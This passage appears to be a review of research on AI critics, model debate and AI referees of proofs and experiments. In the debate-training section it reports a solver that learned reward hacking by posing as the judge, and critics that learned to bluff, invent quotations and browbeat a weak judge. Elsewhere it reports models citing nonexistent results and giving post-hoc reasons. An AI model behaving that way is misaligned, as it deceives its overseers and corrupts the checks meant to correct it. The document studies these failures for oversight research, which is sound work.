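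Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics test around this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Eight models wrote questions for one another, and each then looked for errors in the others' answers to its questions. Each objection had to include a witness, such as a counterexample, a contradiction or a faulty calculation. The critic could also object that the question was badly posed or that the answer left out something needed to check it. The two models could debate the objection before a panel of the other models judged it. If the panel disagreed, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science decided.

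The critics alleged errors in about 620 answers. The panels unanimously upheld 566 of these objections (over 90%), unanimously rejected 10 and sent 44 to people. An upheld objection could still include invented faults, because the rules only required it to identify at least one real, substantial error. The critics also had many real errors to find. For example, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, by GPT-5.4's assessment.

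Under the rules, the judges are supposed to reject an objection if the critic misidentifies the error, even when the answer is wrong. This makes the critic's record more informative, but the wrong answer stands unless another objection succeeds.

Marro and colleagues also argue that a weak model can judge a stronger one's objections. In a separate analysis, GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95% of critiques, even though its own answers were poor. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if about nine in ten of those critiques were valid, as in the main experiment, a judge that approved every critique would have done nearly as well.

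An answer can survive and still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues stress. They compared pairs of surviving answers to the same questions, and GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Contradictions were much more common in pairs that included GPT-3.5 than in pairs from the strongest models. This suggests that fewer wrong answers survive among stronger models, but the comparison cannot detect an error that both models make.

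Some real errors are hard to support with a witness, such as an unidentified false step in an obfuscated argument. A missing step is also harder to demonstrate than a wrong calculation, because the judge has to decide how much detail the argument needs. Requiring witnesses therefore reduces false objections but may lead the judge to accept more flawed arguments.

A critic's evidence for a flaw can also be visual. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adapts DeepSeek's meta-verification to critics of images and compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the alleged fault, which at least show the judge where to look.

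### Rejecting on any objection

Critics that miss too many faults need a different remedy. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error.

When an error is hard to find, a majority vote can be less likely to catch it than a single check. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 3% chance of objecting to a sound one. If five checks are independent, at least one will find the error 83% of the time, but a majority will find it only 16% of the time. However, rejecting a proof whenever any of the five checks objects raises the chance of rejecting a sound one from 3% to 14%.

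Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference to how well a model judged whole proofs, but that its judgments steadily improved when a single objection was enough to reject a proof. Rahman and colleagues had success with majority voting, but they applied it to individual steps, which were usually judged correctly in a single review.

Repeating the same check can also waste effort, so Huang and colleagues developed a *progressive* version. The model first checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks (1 + 2 + 4).

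In a test on 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, all graded by human experts, GPT-5-mini rejected more of the flawed solutions with this method than with a single check, up from about 66% to 82%. It also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, down from 92% to 85%. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct, so some of the "flawed" ones had only small faults.

The method can also help a model improve its own work. When Gemini 3 Pro used progressive checks to revise its solutions to the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its score rose from 13 to 22 out of 42. Checking the whole proof 12 times in each round raised the score only to 17 and used more computation. Six problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the score on one of them fell with both methods.

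### False objections that were true

The fall from 92% to 85% suggests that the progressive method makes more false objections. But some of these objections may be correct, because the people who marked the solutions can also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 70 cases in which a model had rejected a solution that the experts had given full marks:

| Model | Critical error in the solution | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
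|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false objections pointed to critical errors that the experts had missed, and 8 were unfounded. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were unfounded.

The sample is small, and the reviewers were testing their own method, which gave them a reason to side with the models. They also read each model's explanation, which could have persuaded them that a minor gap was critical. Still, the difference between the models is large, and Huang and colleagues published the cases so others can check them.

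Mistakes like these can greatly distort estimates of a critic's accuracy. In the example with 200 arguments, the critic made 27 apparently false objections. If 14 of them had identified real errors that the annotators missed, 30 of its 43 objections would have been valid instead of 16. The annotators and the critic may also have missed some of the same errors. Huang and colleagues could not have found such errors by reviewing only the cases where the model and the experts disagreed.

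## Does a debate between models help the judge?

Debate might remedy false objections, because when one model makes a false claim, its opponent gains by exposing it. The judge then only has to decide which side has the better case. Experiments have given mixed results, however, and critics trained to win often learn to bluff.

### Refuting a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Two models receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

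The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold only for some kinds of question.

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a lie can be easy to refute. Suppose a model says that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A judge working alone would have to test a million numbers. In a debate, the model must also say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If its two figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The model then has to split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

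A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous. Irving and colleagues analyze short debates using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single model's answer can settle questions in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof. If two models debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

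The prime-number example works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. The opponent can't do this with obfuscated arguments, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over the digit in an image by revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the programs could only choose which pixels to reveal and could not falsify them, whereas a model debating in words can make false claims.

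### Results up to 2024

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed and the judge may be able to ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person, but 78% after debates between AI models and 80% after consultancy with one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from debate with stronger models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy, and model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. The judges again could not see the story, so a debater could help just by quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong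 LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy was easy to beat in these experiments with models. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score only 50%. A consultant that chooses its own answer is a fairer comparison, because a strong model is usually right.

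### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, makes this fairer comparison. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and explains why it agrees or disagrees. Both give further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

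The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The same researchers later added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge for accepting everything. If about 61% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 38 out of 100. The judges' scores were:

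| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
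| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the original five pairings, which were tested on puzzles and code, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the pair's consultancy score rose. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points in the three pairings where debate helped, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as they did in consultancy.

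A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, while consultancy pushes judges towards agreement. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed that debate raised accuracy by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings and by 8 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. Debate therefore helped on both measures, though macro-F1 exaggerates the gains.

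The comparison with consultancy can also mislead. On mathematics, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence of its solution than after reading the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy by 6 points for the gpt-oss pair, but it did no better than showing the judge only the solution. The critic may only have offset the harm done by the defence.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. Extra text from the proposer's side did not give the same benefit. On code, judges still did worse with a second, independent consultant than with a debate.

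### Checking the critic or copying it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the mixed results by arguing that debate helps the judge only when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check objections rather than summarise them as testimony.

The first part fits the five original pairings well. Where debate helped, the critic scored higher than a judge who saw only the solution, and a judge who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was better by only 0.7 points, so those judges had little to gain from the critique. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

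For the second part, the researchers checked how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 88–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after a debate.

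This part of the explanation has weaker support. Both parts held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether the judge's checking had a separate effect. A later result also raises doubts about how much the checking achieved. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when the critic was wrong. This was the largest drop among the three pairs they report, even though the same judge had worked through the problem in 98% of its reviewed verdicts on code.

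Some of the drop is probably because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. The review also covered only correct verdicts, so it could not show what the judges did when a critic misled them. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it, although they were instructed to verify the solution themselves.

A judge that copies a better critic will give better verdicts on average, but it offers no protection against the critic's errors, including confabulated objections. The critic in this experiment also had no incentive to mislead, since it could agree with the proposer. The reader who questioned macro-F1 said this made the method a grader with extra steps rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial.

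### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates in which the debaters had to disagree. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerns 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft. The true statement is that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three speeches of up to 100 words.

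Each human judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, the share did not change meaningfully (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the final score is modest, since guessing gives 50%. The judges in the debate group started below 50%, probably because false beliefs led many of them to the wrong statement. If the debate had only made everyone drop those beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. Just over half of the gain could therefore have happened without the judges recognising the better argument.

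The groups were also small, with 507 people divided among five conditions, or about 100 in each. In a group of that size, a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The final 9-point difference between the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance. A third group of judges read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly above chance either.

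Accuracy was somewhat higher among confident judges and when judges' votes were combined. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 28% of judges rated their confidence after the debate at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those judges were right. When the researchers combined individual choices into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion did not help, as participants were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

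### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to weaker models. These are the results for six judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
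| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Debate helped most of these models little or not at all, but all except Gemma-3-4B were far more accurate than the human judges, both before and after it. They had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little. The contrast in the paper's title is about whose answers improve after a debate. A user who only wanted the right answer would still do better to ask Gemini 3 Flash than to show a person the debate.

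To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to be persuaded.

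In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion was more likely to move an outnumbered judge away from the right answer than toward it. Outnumbered judges who had been given a true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. Carro and colleagues could not tell whether the mix of models or the personas caused the difference.

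### Second opinions and assigned sides

The two studies gave their judges different kinds of help. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side, so its choice was a second opinion that a judge could benefit from without understanding the critic's reasons. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend the true statement and the other to defend the false one, so the judge could learn nothing from their disagreement and had to rely on what they wrote.

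That test is harder and more relevant to catching confabulation. Each debater had to find reasons for a conclusion it was given in advance, as in post-hoc rationalisation, and the judge had to decide which debater's reasons were better.

The judges also differed in what they could check. On a programming problem, a critic can offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can trace what happens. On a grid puzzle, the critic can point to an example that does not fit the proposed rule. A judge reading two conflicting accounts of 1970s aviation policy has nothing comparable to test and must decide which account sounds more credible.

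Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, which fits the finding that a critic needs an advantage over the judge. The smallest models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. But the human judges presumably had the largest gap and still improved, so capability alone probably doesn't explain the results. The human judges also had more room to improve than most of the models.

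### Training with debate

In both studies, the models argued without learning from the verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. A method that helps a judge only slightly in any one debate could still matter over thousands of rounds of training.

A model that trains on an AI judge's verdicts can learn to score well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Each round of training went as follows:

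1. A model writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, writes a short critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges eight times whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

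The judge did not learn during training. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one solver without a critic and another with rewards for matching the true answers.

On problems outside the training set, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with an AI judge alone and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, though that gap was only 4.7 points.

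The difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with debate its accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on a task with no known answers, so they need a method that keeps it from falling much as training continues.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

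Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn in a given number of steps. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak. However, the peak figures come from only three runs without a critic, four with debate and one with true answers, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistical method overstates the certainty of the ranking.

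### Critics trained to win

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

The researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that mattered. It eventually learned the same behaviour as a critic with openly adversarial instructions, because it was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution.

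Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because users will see only the solver's first answer and the critic exists only to improve the solver's training. This is a reasonable defence of the method as training, but it also means that nobody should treat the critic's text as a review of the solution. They describe critiques in which the critic used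 bold and capital letters to demand a verdict against a "catastrophic" flaw, and they admit that such tactics do not inspire confidence.

The problem grew when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. A rebuttal from the solver made the verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the normal judge's accuracy. Rebuttals had added nothing with the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found. They may therefore be most useful when the judge cannot solve the problem and the critic makes false claims, although the solver's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

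Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. That solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to make spurious critiques and the exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

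Easy problems may encourage spurious critiques for another reason. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10 debates. Any further wins have to come from false objections. The same incentive exists on harder problems, but the critic has more real errors to find there.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely in response to the critic.

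It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every combination. It then selected the solutions that did best with the judge, to imitate the effect of rewarding them. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, but also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy.

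In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver produced results similar to or worse than those with no critic. One possible reason is that a solver needs long training to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses, and picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions is not enough to show this. Arcadia Alignment's critics also could not reason privately before responding, so they often alleged several errors and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which point the judge had reason to distrust them.

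### Judging only the final answer

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the solver's final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Suppose the solver uses the digit-sum argument that 221 is not prime, and the critic offers 23 as a counterexample. A judge who follows the instruction must still side with the solver, because 221 is not prime. The solver then earns the full reward and the critic earns nothing, even though the critic correctly showed that the argument was bad.

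The rule also removes some of the intended benefit of debate, which was that the judge would need to check only the disputed step. Under the rule, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a judge who sees that a step is wrong may still have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is right anyway, and a weak judge is least able to do that.

The 74.7% accuracy is therefore the share of final answers that were right, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers may rest on flawed reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, graders told to mark the reasoning still passed bad steps because the answer was right. A judge that did the same in this debate would be following its instructions.

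The other two studies have a similar gap, since neither measured how often a debate exposes a bad argument for a true conclusion. Elasky and colleagues scored judges on whether they could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and Carro and colleagues on whether they chose the true statement. Sun and colleagues' flawed solutions with right answers would suit a test of whether debate exposes bad arguments, if the judge ruled on the reasoning and the critic earned a reward only for identifying the actual flaw.

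## Do AI reviewers catch unfounded claims in research and proofs?

Research needs a sound argument as well as a correct conclusion. A mathematician who asks a model to prove a statement usually already suspects it is true, so checking only the conclusion adds little. Someone has to check the argument, and for new mathematics that normally takes experts in the right field. The few tests that compare AI reviewers with such experts are small, but they show which unfounded claims the AI reviewers miss.

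### Research-level proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

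At least two referees read each solution, and the editors used their reports to rate it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second check. Bad writing or citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions". Seventeen of the 39 solutions earned one of the top two ratings.

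The referees repeatedly saw solutions that worked through the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest step. Some solutions justified that step by appealing to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. On a geometry problem posed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement, and then easily deduced the answer.

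On a problem about random processes, the same model cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (a weaker condition that allows some exceptions). The model labeled this step the key point of its proof. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

Random spot checks work poorly on proofs like these because most of the steps a reviewer samples will be careful and routine. The reviewer needs to know which step is hard, and that often takes an expert.

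### ProofCouncil's critics

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe the system that did best in this test. It works as follows:

1. An author model, GPT-5.5 Pro, writes a proof and a list of references.
2. A critic, which is the same model with the same tools, looks for gaps and errors, and the author revises the proof.
3. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the system wipes its memory every three rounds.
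4. When a critic with memory accepts a draft, a fresh critic checks it too. The proof is finished only if the fresh critic accepts it and the author considers it ready.

The author can also put questions to a "council" of other models or ask an agent to run calculations. If no draft passes, the system stops when it runs out of time, money or rounds.

The official verdicts confirm that ProofCouncil's solutions to six of the ten problems were correct up to minor revisions. Two of the six were essentially flawless. One of the others, on problem 2, followed a published paper line by line in places without citing it, and a journal would probably have rejected a human author for that. The system submitted nothing for problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI.

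ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, answering each question once, solved four of the other nine problems. ProofCouncil solved the same four, plus problems 3 and 5, but cost about $350 per problem instead of $12. The improvement wasn't due to the critic alone, since the council also contributed useful ideas on both additional problems.

Schmitt and colleagues say that the critic helped to keep out incorrect solutions on almost every problem. Three cases are more informative:

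| Problem | ProofCouncil's critics | Official verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory: accepted seven drafts. Fresh: rejected all seven. | Major revisions |
| 8 | Accepted the proof | Reject |
| 3 | Rejected every draft | Minor revisions |

The fresh critics were right about Problem 10. The referees thought the approach was correct but the execution far from publishable, and one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. Both kinds of critic were the same model, so they probably disagreed because they had read different things. A critic that remembers its earlier objections may check whether the author has answered them instead of whether the whole proof now works.

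Even with a fresh critic, an author can get a flawed proof accepted by submitting enough drafts. Suppose a fresh critic wrongly accepts a flawed draft 10% of the time. If the author submits seven drafts with the same flaw, and the critics' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Requiring two fresh critics to accept the same draft would lower this to 7%, but they would also reject more sound proofs.

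**Problem 8** was a false acceptance. The proof depended on a technical assertion, stated as a known fact with two citations. One cited work proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. Schmitt and colleagues call the solution incorrect, but the referees thought the assertion was probably true. Their objection was that nobody had proved it and that doing so would take substantial work, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions instead of rejecting the solution.

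Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, in three stages. Given only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recommended major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the assertion was unproved. The last stage is weak evidence of understanding, since the model may have deferred to the referees. The first stage resembles the experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which graders noticed something odd in a solution and excused it. A reviewer of new research normally has no human solution to consult.

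On Problem 3, the critic may have raised a valid objection, though Schmitt and colleagues count it as a mistake. In the problem, some weights add up to 1, and you keep each one independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the kept ones total at least *p* with probability at least *p*. With two weights of ½ and *p* = 0.6, for example, you need to keep both to reach 0.6, and the chance of that is only 0.36, so *p* = 0.6 fails.

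ProofCouncil proved that the rule fails for every *p* between ⅓ and 1 except ½. It also proved that the rule holds for certain fractions, such as ⅓ and ¼, but did not settle the remaining values below ⅓. The mathematicians who set the problem had a proof only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that covering everything up to ⅓ could be about as hard as solving a conjecture almost 40 years old. The referees found ProofCouncil's partial answer correct and new. A critic whose job was to accept only complete proofs could reasonably have rejected it. Schmitt and colleagues do not report the critic's objections, so we can't tell whether those objections were false.

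### Misread problems

Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians and received feedback on 21 of the results. Five were complete solutions, two looked promising, and eight made useful partial progress. Reviewers found no mathematically false results among the outputs presented as solutions to the stated problem.

However, two outputs solved an easier problem than the one the mathematician had in mind. Schmitt and colleagues think the critic is unlikely to catch this because it shares the author's reading of the question. In Ou's experiments with planted topics, a reviewer could find the error by checking the user's original words. Here the critic had those words but probably misread them in the same way as the author, so only someone who knew the intended meaning could correct the error.

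### The third batch

First Proof repeated the test in October 2026 with new problems, newer models and a penalty for wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, answering alone, solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and scoring changed. The change in ProofCouncil's score also doesn't show that its critic improved, since First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among its new models.

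Building a larger system around a model does not always help. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four problems. Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three but submitted only five solutions, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It scored zero on the five problems it left unanswered, whereas submitting solutions would have risked negative scores. Declining to answer also saves referees from reading a bad proof.

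Citations remained a weakness even when the mathematics was right. Referees judged them adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

Experts can't referee everything this carefully. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems in a single day that October. About 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier work.

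AI graders could do some of this reading, and the referees' reports can be used to test them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from 16 second-batch solutions on which the referees agreed. Because 13 of the 16 solutions are flawed, graders also need to identify the errors the referees found.

### Experiments with a planted flaw

Most research claims rest on experiments, so a reviewer has to check whether the experiment could support the claim. For example, researchers might tune their own method more carefully than the method they compare it with, or let a model see the test data in advance. The results could then be accurate without supporting the conclusion.

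Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models notice such problems. They took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and had a model describe each one, typically in about 1,050 words. They then had a model make a second version with one flaw in the method, usually by changing about 2% of the text, which produced 1,858 pairs. The models under test saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design each time.

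Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing the original in both orders about 78–79% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. Fable 5 declined to answer some or all of the questions on 7.8% of the pairs, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 scores 73.5%.

When each order is counted separately, the two best models were right 86–88% of the time. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs, which implies that its choice depended on the order in about 46% of them. The best models' choices depended on the order in roughly one pair in six.

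When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order that put the original first. This could mean the model was just picking the first design, so Ebadian and colleagues had another model read its reasons in the cases where it was right. Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 76%. The models could therefore often identify the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed design in the other.

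### Reasons for choosing the flawed design

In one example, the flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. The model called this a red flag when the original came first, but praised the same choice for isolating the effect under study when the original came second. Like the opposite arguments about a river and a salt flat that Arcuschin and colleagues collected, this reversal suggests that the order influenced the verdict and that at least some of the stated reasons were post hoc.

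Ebadian and colleagues found several recurring mistakes in the reasoning behind wrong choices:

- **Detail as rigour.** A model preferred a design that openly disclosed a small leak of information over one that gave less detail.
- **Convention as validity.** A model treated common practice in the field as evidence that a method was sound.
- **Borrowed justifications.** A model repeated the flawed design's own explanation of why its method was appropriate.
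- **False memories.** A model said it remembered the original paper and misquoted it in support of the flawed version.

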